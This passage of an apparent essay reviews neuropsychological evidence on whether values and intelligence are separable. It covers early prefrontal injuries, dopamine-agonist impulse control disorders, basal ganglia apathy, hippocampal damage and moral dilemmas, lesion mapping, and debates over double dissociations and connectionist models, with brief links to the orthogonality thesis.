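Referral bias is another concern. G.K. and M.H. came to the researchers' attention because of their behaviour, and a child who recovers well from a frontal injury is unlikely to appear in a psychiatric case report. Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues reduced this problem in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (2009) by studying all seven patients in the Iowa registry who met fixed criteria, including prefrontal damage by the age of 62 months. They looked for severe social impairment with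 generally normal intelligence, the profile that Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton had described in 1948 in a man known as J.P. As a toddler, J.P. wandered more than a mile from home despite severe whippings. He later stole cars for joyrides and never held a job for more than a few months.

| Patient | Age at injury | IQ | Social functioning | Damage to the underside of the vmPFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
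| 1 | before birth | 84 | severely impaired | partial, right side |
| 2 | birth | 96 | severely impaired | none visible |
| 3 | 7 days | 71 | severely impaired | none visible |
| 4 | 3 months | 98 | severely impaired | none visible |
| 5 | 16 months | 99 | severely impaired | partial, both sides |
| 6 | 56 months | 106 | severely impaired | partial, right side |
| 7 | 62 months | 93 | roughly normal | severe, right side |

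Five of the seven patients fitted the profile of social impairment without intellectual impairment. Patient 3 had both impairments, and Patient 7, a girl of nine, had neither. But Patients 4 and 5 match the 1999 pair almost exactly in sex, cause and age at injury, so they are probably the same people. Without them, three of the five remaining patients fitted the profile. The psychologist who rated the patients' conduct also knew the purpose of the study.

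A comparison group of seven people had childhood brain damage outside the frontal lobes. None had severe social problems, although the five who were still at school all needed special educational help. The other two were adults with degrees, jobs and spouses. These cases make it less likely that early damage anywhere in the brain would have the same effect as frontal damage.

The scans make it hard to attribute the profile to vmPFC damage in particular. Three of the six severely impaired patients had no visible damage to the underside of the vmPFC, while the girl who developed normally had lost at least 75% of that area on the right. Every patient had damage at the front tip of the frontal lobe or in the white matter beneath the cortex, so the injuries may have disconnected a vmPFC that looked intact. To explain the girl's normal development, Anderson and colleagues suggest that social conduct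 may depend more on the right side in males and the left in females. B.W. doesn't fit that pattern, because he is male and his visible malformation was on the left. He also had epilepsy and abnormal cells in his left amygdala, which could have contributed to his behaviour.

Larger studies of children agree only in part. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that earlier damage generally does more harm to moral thinking, and cite a study in which 16 children with frontal damage reasoned less maturely than healthy children. A study of 25 young people with head injuries, however, found no difference in moral maturity. *Impairments of emotion and real-world complex behavior following childhood- or adult-onset damage* (2006) supports the more cautious conclusion that childhood damage is at least as harmful in the long run as adult damage.

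### Acquiring values and using them

Despite these problems, the early cases suggest that frontal regions are important for acquiring moral knowledge. The brain must be able to retain that knowledge without an intact vmPFC, since EVR, an adult patient, passed the moral tests. Damage in adulthood mainly affects how people use the values they have already learned, while damage in infancy can also affect whether they learn them. This difference matters for any comparison with the training signals of an AI system.

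This makes the component claim harder to state. A healthy adult's brain may have no single part that carries values, because one region can help the person learn a moral rule, others can store it, and the first may still be needed to act on it. The early cases show that a child can acquire ordinary language and knowledge while moral development goes badly wrong. But an infant's brain is still developing, and may never acquire the normal layout that researchers assume when they draw inferences from damage.

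## Parkinson's medication and basal ganglia damage: new desires and lost initiative

Most of the patients discussed so far lost something, such as prudence, guilt or the ability to learn from punishment. Some people with Parkinson's disease seem to gain a desire instead. The disease destroys brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. *Dopamine agonists* relieve the symptoms by acting on the same receptors as dopamine, but some people who take them develop *impulse control disorders*, in which they gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. These disorders are a good test of the objection that patients only lose values, because someone who starts gambling compulsively is clearly pursuing something.

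Damage to the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain, can have the opposite effect. Some people with this damage do almost nothing on their own initiative, yet answer questions and solve problems well when asked.

### How a drug could strengthen a desire

The leading explanation is that a dose large enough to restore movement may overstimulate the reward system, because Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system unevenly. In the early years, the disease mostly reduces the dopamine supply to the upper part of the striatum, which helps control movement. The lower part, which is more involved in reward, keeps more of its supply.

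This could distort learning as follows:

1. A man plays a slot machine and wins. The win is better than he expected, so his dopamine cells fire in a burst, and he becomes more inclined to play again.
2. He plays again and loses. The cells briefly fire less, which would normally make him less inclined to play.
3. The agonist keeps stimulating the receptors whatever the cells do, so it partly masks the drop.
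4. Wins keep their effect on him and losses have less, so his urge to play grows while his money runs out.

Experiments on learning broadly fit this account. In *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) report that unmedicated patients learn better from negative feedback and medicated patients from positive feedback. The second pattern is stronger in patients with impulse control disorders. When young patients who had never taken medication started an agonist, they became better at learning from rewards and worse at learning from punishments. Blair's psychopathic offenders also learned poorly from losses in his points game, but in the Parkinson's patients a drug produced the change.

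### How common the disorders are

The best-known survey is DOMINION, which Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010) published as *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. They interviewed 3,090 medicated patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada, and the raters did not know which drugs each patient took. When interviewed, 13.6% of patients had at least one of the four main disorders: compulsive shopping (5.7%), problem gambling (5.0%), binge eating (4.3%) and compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5%). Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these disorders, compared with 6.9% of the others.

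A one-time survey misses people whose problems have ended or not yet begun. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) interviewed 411 French patients every year for up to five years. Of those who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 46.1% developed one within five years. The estimate was 51.5% for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4% for those who never had, though the second estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 5% to 30%). Risk was higher with larger doses and with longer treatment.

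Reviews from 2026 still rely on this cohort for the five-year risk. Newer studies mostly count current cases, and their results vary widely. *Uric Acid and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* found disorders in 24.4% of 172 Polish patients, while *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* found symptoms in 42 of 90 Brazilian patients (46.6%). The Brazilian study used a screening questionnaire, which probably picks up milder problems than an interview.

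None of these studies assigned drugs at random. Younger patients are more prone to the disorders and may also be more likely to receive agonists, which would exaggerate the drugs' apparent effect. But people without Parkinson's disease who take agonists for pituitary tumours are also at risk. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, which covers research up to June 2026, found that agonists multiplied their odds of a disorder by about 2.4. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour but not statistically significant for gambling or shopping. Newly diagnosed Parkinson's patients who have not started treatment have no more of these problems than healthy people. The drugs are therefore very likely a cause.

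### What happens when patients stop

In the French cohort, the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists, but cutting the dose had much less effect. In an earlier analysis of the cohort, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) found that the disorders remained common even among patients who had cut their daily dose by more than half. The rate was still significantly higher than among people who had never taken agonists, except in patients who had stopped completely.

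Stopping dopamine agonists is often hard because movement may get worse, and some patients go through a withdrawal syndrome with panic attacks, depression and cravings for the drug. Thobois and colleagues followed patients who stopped taking agonists after surgery to implant brain stimulators. The patients' compulsions improved, but their apathy got worse.

A Parkinson's patient can develop a desire on a drug and lose it after stopping. Brain injuries can't provide this kind of evidence when the damage is permanent, as it usually is. If the drug changes what the patient wants but leaves their skills the same, it comes close to meeting one half of Sternberg's criterion for separate processes.

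### Planning in pursuit of the new desire

Some patients with these disorders end up divorced, bankrupt or in prison. These outcomes don't show whether the patients have become less capable, because a man who gambles away his savings may be effectively pursuing what he now wants most. Standard tests are a better way to compare the abilities of patients with and without the disorders.

*Impulse Control Disorder in Parkinson's Disease* (Martini, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies, covering 625 Parkinson's patients with impulse control disorder and 938 without it. All were on medication and none had dementia. The two groups did not differ significantly in abstract reasoning, working memory, verbal fluency or the ability to hold back a response. Patients with the disorder were worse at switching between rules, by about half a standard deviation, and at making decisions involving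 rewards, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

The result for rewards is weaker evidence of lost ability than it looks. Two of the eight studies behind it used a questionnaire asking whether people would take a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Someone who prefers €5 today to €20 in six months scores badly, but that preference isn't necessarily a lack of skill. Most of the other studies used tasks such as the Iowa Gambling Task, in which poor choices do cost money. The combined result also loses statistical significance if any one of four studies is left out.

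Difficulty switching rules is harder to explain as a preference. The non-significant results also don't show that everything else is intact. For abstract reasoning, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate impairment to a slight advantage. The differences in working memory and response inhibition each become significant when a single study is omitted.

Planning seems fairly well preserved in Parkinson's patients with impulse control disorders. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe an experiment in which these patients solved the Tower of London puzzle as accurately and quickly as patients without the disorders, although they took slightly longer to make the first move. The puzzle is much like the one that the young adults with early frontal damage failed. The same review cites conflicting studies, one that found worse abstract reasoning and flexibility in affected patients and another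 that found their mental abilities declined more slowly over three and a half years. Martini, Weis and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Cognitive Profile on Impulse Control Disorders Presence and Severity*, tested 326 patients and found the disorders about as common in people with normal cognition as in those with mild impairment or dementia. General intellectual decline therefore doesn't seem to cause the disorders.

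These tests don't measure how well patients plan to get what they crave, but their everyday behavior offers some evidence. Patients who become addicted to their Parkinson's medication hoard it and find ways to get more, and patients with other compulsions often hide them from their families, which takes foresight. But those who gamble compulsively do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task and don't change their strategy as they keep losing. They seem to plan well when arranging to gamble but decide poorly while gambling, which is a failure by their own standards only if they gamble to win rather than to play.

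### People who start almost nothing

In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) described three people who became profoundly inert after poisoning damaged their basal ganglia on both sides. They had little or no trouble moving, and their intellectual abilities were normal. The inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. Laplane and Dubois (2001) later called the condition *Auto-Activation Deficit* and noted that patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is prompting them.

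Ali-Chérif and colleagues described a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she was badly sunburnt at the beach because she stayed where she was lying after the shade of her umbrella moved away.

Habib's *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes then damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, on both sides of his brain. For more than seven years afterwards, he would sit silently opposite his neurologist until asked a question, answer it briefly and sensibly, and fall silent again. If the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he said "nothing". His memory was intact and he still did some teaching, but he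 failed the card-sorting test that EVR had passed and hadn't found even the first rule after 50 attempts.

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) reports detailed scores from a three-year follow-up of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose basal ganglia were damaged when a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. Four months after the overdose, he showed too little initiative to complete the tests. The table gives some of his later results.

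| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words named in a category | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| Card-sorting rules found | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Between the two dates, his ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began choosing films and going shopping, and said he had started to dream again. Riveros and colleagues concluded that his motivation had recovered while his cognitive problems had stayed much the same. That is broadly right, except that his word-naming score nearly doubled. The task requires people to keep producing words without further prompting, so a lack of initiative may partly explain his low score at 15 months.

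Habib describes the opposite course in a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the basal ganglia. His memory and abstract reasoning recovered over a year, but he still went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day unless somebody urged him to do something.

*Disconnecting force from money* describes an experiment that compared acting on instruction with acting for a reward. Patients squeezed a handgrip either as hard as the experimenter told them to or to win money, with more effort earning more. They could adjust their grip to instructions, but they did not squeeze harder for larger sums. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* proposes that such patients process the emotional side of a situation normally but that the prospect of a reward no longer prompts them to act, which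 would explain this result.

### Ability without goals

Auto-activation deficit fits the objection that patients only lose values. The professor had few goals of his own and didn't acquire a strange new one, and his ability was of little use to him unless someone else gave him a goal. With so few goals, his intelligence can't be measured by how well he achieved them, as Armstrong's definition requires. The medicated gambler still has his own goals, and one of them has become much stronger. That goal may not be entirely new, since a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems makes these disorders more likely, and many grow out of earlier hobbies.

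But the professor's case counts against the idea that an intelligent mind will find worthwhile goals for itself and pursue them, because he had no questions of his own even though he could reason well about those he was given.

His case also complicates the debate about moral judgment and motivation. "I do things just because I ought to," he said, "without any liking or enthusiasm." He seems to be the reverse of the patients Roskies had in mind, because he apparently felt no desire to get up or eat, but the judgment that he should was enough to get him out of bed. A follower of Hume could reply that the patient must still have had a faint desire to do what he ought.

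### Do compulsions count as values?

A critic can accept that agonists create powerful urges but deny that these urges are values. On this view, a person's values are the desires they would endorse on reflection, so a gambler who hates his gambling doesn't value it.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward and the cues that predict it, but not the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum never ate voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Parkinson's patients with apathy also gave milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness. In addiction, "wanting" can grow while liking stays the same or fades, and the urges may persist despite a sincere wish to quit.

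The split between wanting and liking fits the medicated patients reasonably well. Martini and colleagues found that those with impulse control disorders reported slightly less capacity for pleasure than other patients, although only two studies had measured it. *Punding*, a related side effect in which patients spend hours sorting objects or taking things apart, is often unrewarding, yet patients become anxious or annoyed when interrupted. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting and liking normally go together and separate mostly when something interferes with dopamine. Agonists interfere with dopamine, so the split could be real in these patients and still be unusual in healthy people.

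Some patients plainly don't endorse their urges. Scanferla and Djamshidian mention a man on increasing doses of an agonist who adopted cats and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which distressed and confused him. But many others don't think their behaviour is a problem. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a man who hides his gambling from his wife may be ashamed of it or may be hiding it so that he can continue.

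Regret after stopping the drug doesn't settle the matter either, because the person who condemns the gambling no longer has the desire that drove it. A more informative test would be to ask patients still taking the drug whether they would give up the urge if their movement stayed just as good, and then to offer them a way to resist it, such as a ban from local casinos.

Some patients develop what doctors call reckless generosity, and give away so much that they damage their finances. A patient like this might well defend his gifts as the right thing to do. His case would also show that a drug can push someone towards helping others, not only towards his own gratification.

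The orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent be guided by its goals, not that it endorse them. The man who was horrified by his urge to kill cats had ordinary values that conflicted with the urge, so he would probably have used his intelligence to resist it. A patient who sees nothing wrong with his gambling, and arranges his money and his excuses around it, is much closer to an agent with a different goal.

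## Whether a double dissociation shows separate parts

Nearly all the patients discussed so far kept much of their measured intelligence while their conduct, desires or concern for others changed. As in Teuber's example of sight and touch, the impaired function may have been the more fragile one. The opposite pattern, in which patients lose their abilities but keep their concern for others, is still missing.

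Memory research shows how much the opposite case can matter. HM, whose surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, could still repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Most psychologists in the 1960s could easily explain this, because they thought that everything entered long-term memory through short-term memory. On that model, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something extra, which HM had lost. Then, as Davies recounts, Elizabeth Warrington came across KF, a man with a head injury who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. When she told her colleague Tim Shallice, he replied that this was theoretically impossible. They published the case together, and it helped overturn the model.

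A patient who stayed kind while losing intelligence would be similarly awkward for the view that decent conduct is just more fragile than intelligence.

### Concern that outlasts memory

Alzheimer's disease usually impairs memory first, then reasoning and language. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that patients in the advanced stages could still enjoy things and suffer, but no longer had *critical interests*, which come from a person's convictions about what makes a life good. Jaworska (1999) disagreed in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, arguing that people can value something without being able to think about their life as a whole.

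Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. A smoker who wants a cigarette might be delighted to lose the craving. Someone who values honesty would think it a mistake to stop caring about it, and thinks less of himself when he lies. Neither attitude depends on remembering recent events. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient whom the psychologist Steven Sabat interviewed for his research. Dr B came to believe he was contributing to an important scientific project, and preferred it to the games at his day centre, which he saw as a way to fill time.

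Jaworska's argument is about how doctors and families should treat such patients, and she chose her examples to show that some of them can still value things. The examples don't show how common this is, or whether a patient's values are the same as before the illness.

HM is another example. The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, described him as altruistic and courteous, with high moral standards. When she asked him about his surgeon, he said, "What he learned about me helped others too, I'm glad about that." But HM had lost one ability and kept his general intelligence, and nobody tested his values thoroughly.

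Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, gathered more systematic evidence by asking relatives how far patients with three diseases still seemed to be the same person. The diseases were Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, which often changes a person's conduct early on, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys the nerve cells that control movement. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, 248 people took part. Patients no longer seemed to be themselves when their moral character had deteriorated. After the researchers accounted for moral change, memory loss had no measurable effect. Of the three diseases, frontotemporal dementia altered perceived identity most.

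The result suggests that moral change and memory loss vary separately enough for families to tell them apart, which would be surprising if both simply tracked the decline of a single intelligence. It does not directly show that Alzheimer's patients kept their values, because the relatives were judging identity. The ratings may also influence each other. A husband who feels that his wife has become a stranger may therefore judge her character more harshly.

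The other half of the double dissociation therefore probably exists, but the evidence for it comes from conversations and family questionnaires, which are much less rigorous than EVR's test scores.

### When memory damage changes moral judgment

Losing memory can also affect moral judgment. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested five men in whom an autoimmune illness had shrunk the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. People need this structure, deep in the temporal lobe, to form memories of events. The five men still reasoned as well as the 11 healthy men in the comparison group.

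Each man read 50 short scenarios and said whether he would do what each one proposed. Some had no moral content, such as one about choosing a route to harvest more turnips. The impersonal scenarios included one about keeping the cash from a lost wallet. In the selfish ones, a person could gain by doing something terrible, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect a car's leather seats. The hardest scenarios weighed one life against several. In one, a submarine captain can save his crew's oxygen only by shooting a sailor who is already dying.

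| Scenario | Hippocampal patients who said yes | Healthy men who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| No moral content | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Selfish | 0% | 2.7% |
| One life against several | 33.8% | 65.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The patients were unwilling to kill one person even to save others, and most said they had simply followed a feeling that it was wrong. Their skin responses were stronger than the healthy men's in every kind of scenario. Healthy men also described horror at the killing, but then pictured what would happen afterwards and thought about the survivors. Most of the patients did not picture these scenes in particular detail.

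Patients with vmPFC damage tend to do the opposite, accepting the killing more readily than healthy people do. McCormick and colleagues compared their own patients, who said yes 33.8% of the time, with six vmPFC patients from the 2007 study of moral dilemmas, who had said yes 70.5% of the time. That difference is significant, but 70.5% is only slightly more than the 65.0% for the healthy men in McCormick's study. The claim that the two injuries have opposite effects therefore relies on comparing each group of patients with the healthy people in its own study. Carl Craver and colleagues, moreover, found no unusual reluctance in patients whose damage included the hippocampus. But they asked what was morally acceptable, not what the patients would do, which may have made the question less upsetting.

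If McCormick's explanation is right, these men may have had ordinary values. They didn't want anyone to die, but they had trouble imagining the survivors, so the one death dominated their decision. Someone who saw only their answers might conclude they had adopted a strict rule against killing. So a loss of ability can look like a change of values, which makes it harder to find patients who have lost an ability but kept the same values.

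Relatives of the five men also reported that the men had become more easily overwhelmed, more dependent and more withdrawn. The men's changes in traits such as insensitivity and impulsiveness did not differ significantly from those in vmPFC patients. With groups of five and seven, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the relatives still described changes in more than memory.

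### Lesion maps from 344 patients

Famous patients such as EVR and HM are few, and their injuries are messy. With a large group, researchers can compare injuries throughout the brain. *Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making in the prefrontal cortex* (Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues, 2012) used records from 344 patients in the Iowa registry, 165 of whom had frontal damage.

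Four of their tasks measured *cognitive control*, which is the ability to direct one's own attention and responses. Patients switched between numbers and letters while joining dots, sorted cards by a changing rule, named the ink colour of words that spelled other colours, and listed words beginning with a given letter. The Iowa Gambling Task served as the measure of valuation. The mapping worked like this:

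1. An expert traced each patient's damage onto a standard brain, which the computer divided into tiny cubes.
2. For each cube, the computer compared the scores of patients whose damage included it with the scores of everyone else.
3. It marked the cubes where damage went with reliably worse scores.
4. The researchers repeated this for every task and measured how far the resulting maps overlapped.

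The map for the gambling task barely overlapped with any of the four control maps. Poor gambling scores were associated with damage to the left vmPFC, while poor control scores were mostly associated with damage higher up, on the outer side of the frontal lobes or in the *anterior cingulate*, a region near the midline. This is better evidence of a division than any pair of case reports, because nobody selected the patients for a striking combination of symptoms.

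It is weaker evidence of a division between abilities and *values*. Before making the maps, Gläscher and colleagues statistically removed the influence of verbal skill, spatial skill and two kinds of memory. This is a sensible way to isolate what each task specifically measures, but it also removes much of what people mean by intelligence. If a region contributed to both tasks through one of those skills, the procedure would tend to hide the connection.

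The lack of overlap also depends partly on the statistical threshold the researchers chose, because a cube appears on a map only if the evidence for it passes that threshold. Damage to one cube could clearly impair gambling, while the evidence that it also impairs card-sorting falls just short. The maps would then show no overlap there, even though the cube mattered for both tasks.

One region seemed to serve both functions. In the 104 patients who had completed all four control tasks, damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate was associated with poor scores on the factor the tasks shared. But when the researchers compared control with gambling in the 62 patients who had completed everything, damage there was not clearly linked more to one than to the other. Gläscher and colleagues suggest that the two networks interact in this region and describe them as only partly separate.

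The gambling score is the biggest problem because doing well requires a player to care about winning, remember how each deck has paid, and change decks when a good one turns bad. Hippocampal patients also do badly, but for a different reason from vmPFC patients. They develop no preference for any deck, apparently because they can't learn which ones pay, and reducing the demands on their memory doesn't help. J.S. was callous but played well. The maps may therefore separate the ability to control one's responses from the ability to learn which options pay, without showing where concern for other people belongs.

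### A region with several jobs

Even a perfect map would show only where damage lowers a score, and the same place may serve several functions. The vmPFC seems to contribute to memory and imagination as well as to valuation and emotion. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with vmPFC damage can describe a single moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people can. But when they recount a whole event, they leave out much of what happened, and they have similar trouble imagining future events. The review suggests that the hippocampus builds each scene, while the vmPFC starts the process and moves it on to the next scene.

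A patient called LG shows how this could affect behaviour. A researcher asked him to find his way from the town centre to his workplace. He set off correctly, then turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he got there, he could say where he should have been. Frequent reminders of the destination solved the problem. LG still wanted to reach the right place and knew where it was, but the goal stopped guiding him when he had to choose a street.

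According to the *shared-substrate objection*, the same tissue supports both judgment and valuation. For example, a man deciding whether to spend his rent money on a holiday can give the rent its proper weight only if he thinks ahead to the end of the month, imagines the landlord at the door, and feels some of the dread now. If an injury prevents him from imagining all this, he will spend the money as though he didn't mind being evicted. An observer can't tell from the purchase whether he has lost a value or the foresight he needs to act on it.

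A defender of the component claim can reply that neighbouring tissue may do different jobs. Tumours and burst blood vessels destroy large areas, so a single injury could damage both a circuit for imagining the future and a separate one for assigning worth to it. Davies points out that this is why neuropsychologists distrust inferences from impairments that occur together.

The reply is fair, but it means accepting that these patients don't isolate valuation. It also doesn't answer a deeper version of the objection, which is that even a separate valuation circuit would need information about the outcomes it evaluates. McCormick's patients seem to have had an intact emotional response to killing, but their choices still changed because they could imagine less about the survivors. So damage to an ability can change which outcomes influence a person, whether or not a separate part assigns worth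 to those outcomes.

### How one resource can imitate two parts

Even if neurologists found two patients with clearly opposite symptoms, the pattern might still come from different amounts of damage to a single system. Shallice called this kind of misleading pattern a *resource artefact*.

In a hypothetical case, solving puzzles and behaving considerately both depend on one resource, and a healthy person has 100 units of it. The score for considerate behavior equals the number of units left. The puzzle-solving score stays at 100 until only 60 units remain, then falls by three points for each further unit lost.

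| | Units left | Puzzle score | Conduct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alice | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Brian | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Alice looks like EVR, with perfect test scores and poor conduct. Brian looks like her opposite, because he is better at considerate conduct than at puzzles. Both have lost some of the same resource, and Brian has lost more of it, but a researcher who compared each patient's two scores would find a double dissociation.

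Comparing the patients with each other shows the mistake, because Alice does better than Brian at both tasks. A single resource is ruled out only if Alice does better at puzzles and Brian does better at considerate conduct. One resource can't produce that result if having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task.

The evidence from real patients falls short of this standard. EVR would certainly have scored higher than Dr B on an intelligence test, and Dr B may well have been more considerate than EVR, but nobody measured their conduct on the same scale. Strohminger and Nichols come closer, because they compared relatives' reports across diseases. Ideally, researchers would give the same intelligence test and the same measure of concern to patients with frontotemporal dementia and patients with Alzheimer's disease, then check whether each group did better than the other on a different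 measure.

### Plaut's network

Even a double dissociation would not establish that each function has its own part. The psychologist David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double dissociation without modularity* describes opposite impairments in a computer model of reading that he had built with Shallice. The model was an artificial neural network with no part dedicated to either function.

Two patients, CAV and PW, had unusual reading problems. CAV could read 55% of abstract words, such as "truth", but only 36% of concrete words, such as "table". PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain has one part for concrete words and another for abstract words.

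Plaut and Shallice's network learned 40 words. It worked from a word's spelling to its meaning, and from there to its pronunciation. It represented a meaning as a set of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. The network arrived at a meaning in two stages:

1. Connections running forward from the letters produced a rough first version of the meaning.
2. A loop of *clean-up* connections repeatedly adjusted this version until it settled on the exact meaning.

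Every word used both stages, but to different degrees. Concrete words have many features that tend to occur together, so the clean-up loop could repair a poor first version. Abstract words have fewer such features, so they depended more on an accurate first version. When Plaut removed 20% of the forward connections, the network became very bad at abstract words but stayed fairly good at concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the clean-up connections, its performance fell more on concrete words.

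The same thing could happen with intelligence and concern. Suppose two parts of the brain, one for working memory and one for emotion, both contribute to solving puzzles and to considerate conduct. Solving puzzles depends 80% on working memory and 20% on emotion, perhaps because people need some interest in the answer. Considerate conduct depends 40% on working memory and 60% on emotion.

| | Puzzle score | Conduct score |
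|---|---|---|
| Half of working memory lost | 60 | 80 |
| Half of emotion lost | 90 | 70 |

These two patients pass the test that Alice and Brian failed, since each beats the other at one task. This shows that at least two things can vary separately. But neither part serves only values or only ability, so injury to either would change both scores. A patient who lost the emotional part entirely would score 40 for conduct and 80 for puzzles. By Sternberg's criterion, puzzle-solving and considerate conduct are not separate modules.

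### Bullinaria's reply

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts Plaut's results but thinks the dispute is largely about the word "module". Plaut damaged two places with different functions, and the damage had different effects. Someone who calls those places modules will say that the double dissociation did reveal modules, but not their functions.

In 1995, Bullinaria and Nick Chater also tested whether a double dissociation could arise in a network whose work is spread evenly across all its connections. They trained networks on items that followed a rule and on exceptions to it, then damaged the networks in various ways. Small networks easily produced double dissociations, because a single unit can matter so much in them that it acts as a module. In larger networks the double dissociations disappeared, and exceptions were always more vulnerable than regular items. Since a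 human brain has billions of cells, such single-unit effects seem unlikely to explain the double dissociations seen in patients.

Bullinaria later found an exception. Irregular English verbs such as "go" tend to be common, and a network learns common items better. When he made the irregular items about 30 times as common as the regular ones, the advantage of being common nearly balanced the advantage of being regular. Light damage then mostly affected the regular items, while heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. By combining different kinds and amounts of damage, he could get a true double dissociation from an evenly spread network. This took careful tuning, but he points out that real languages contain this sort of balance, because rare irregular words tend to die out or become regular.

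Chance can also produce opposite patterns. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a single-route network as the two tails of a bell curve. If enough copies of a network are randomly damaged, a few will do unusually badly on one kind of item and a few on the other. Davies reports a later experiment in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each with a random 1% of its connections removed. By a strict definition, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one did the reverse.

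Patients injured in infancy raise a further difficulty, because their injuries also affected what they learned. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network on past tenses under each of two handicaps. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs right and 22% of irregular ones. When they left the connections intact but hid the regular ending in 60% of cases, as if a child had not heard it, the network got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones.

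A girl who doesn't register other children's distress might grow up callous but good at arithmetic even if the same learning system handled both values and arithmetic. So the early frontal cases can't by themselves show that the brain has a separate place for values.

### How much a double dissociation should count

These counterexamples show that a double dissociation doesn't prove that two functions have separate parts. But Davies treats the inference to separate parts as an inference to the best explanation, and thinks that careful neuropsychologists never claimed proof. *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* goes further, arguing that inferences from dissociations are more secure than the inferences about mental structure that researchers draw in cognitive neuroscience.

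Davies uses probabilities to show how much a double dissociation can support one theory over another. Let DD stand for the finding that two patients have opposite impairments. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that there are two systems and not one change as follows:

odds after DD = odds before DD × (probability of DD if there are two systems ÷ probability of DD if there is one)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Davies illustrates it with an imaginary brain that has only two locations, left and right, and two patients with damage in different locations:

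1. If one system does both tasks, opposite impairments are a fluke. Say that the probability is 0.001.
2. If there are two systems, one in each location, opposite impairments are much more likely. Say 0.1.
3. If there are two systems but both are spread over the whole brain, opposite impairments are again a fluke, with a probability of 0.001.
4. If the two arrangements in steps 2 and 3 are equally likely, the probability of DD given two systems is halfway between 0.1 and 0.001, which is 0.0505.
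5. The likelihood ratio is 0.0505 ÷ 0.001, or 50.5.

Someone who began with even odds should now be about 98% confident that there are two systems, while someone who had thought two systems a thousand times less likely than one should still think them about 20 times less likely. If nobody knows where the damage is, the likelihood ratio falls to 25.5, because the patients might have damage in the same place, in which case two separately located systems would not produce opposite impairments. Knowing where an injury is can therefore help settle a question about how the mind is structured.

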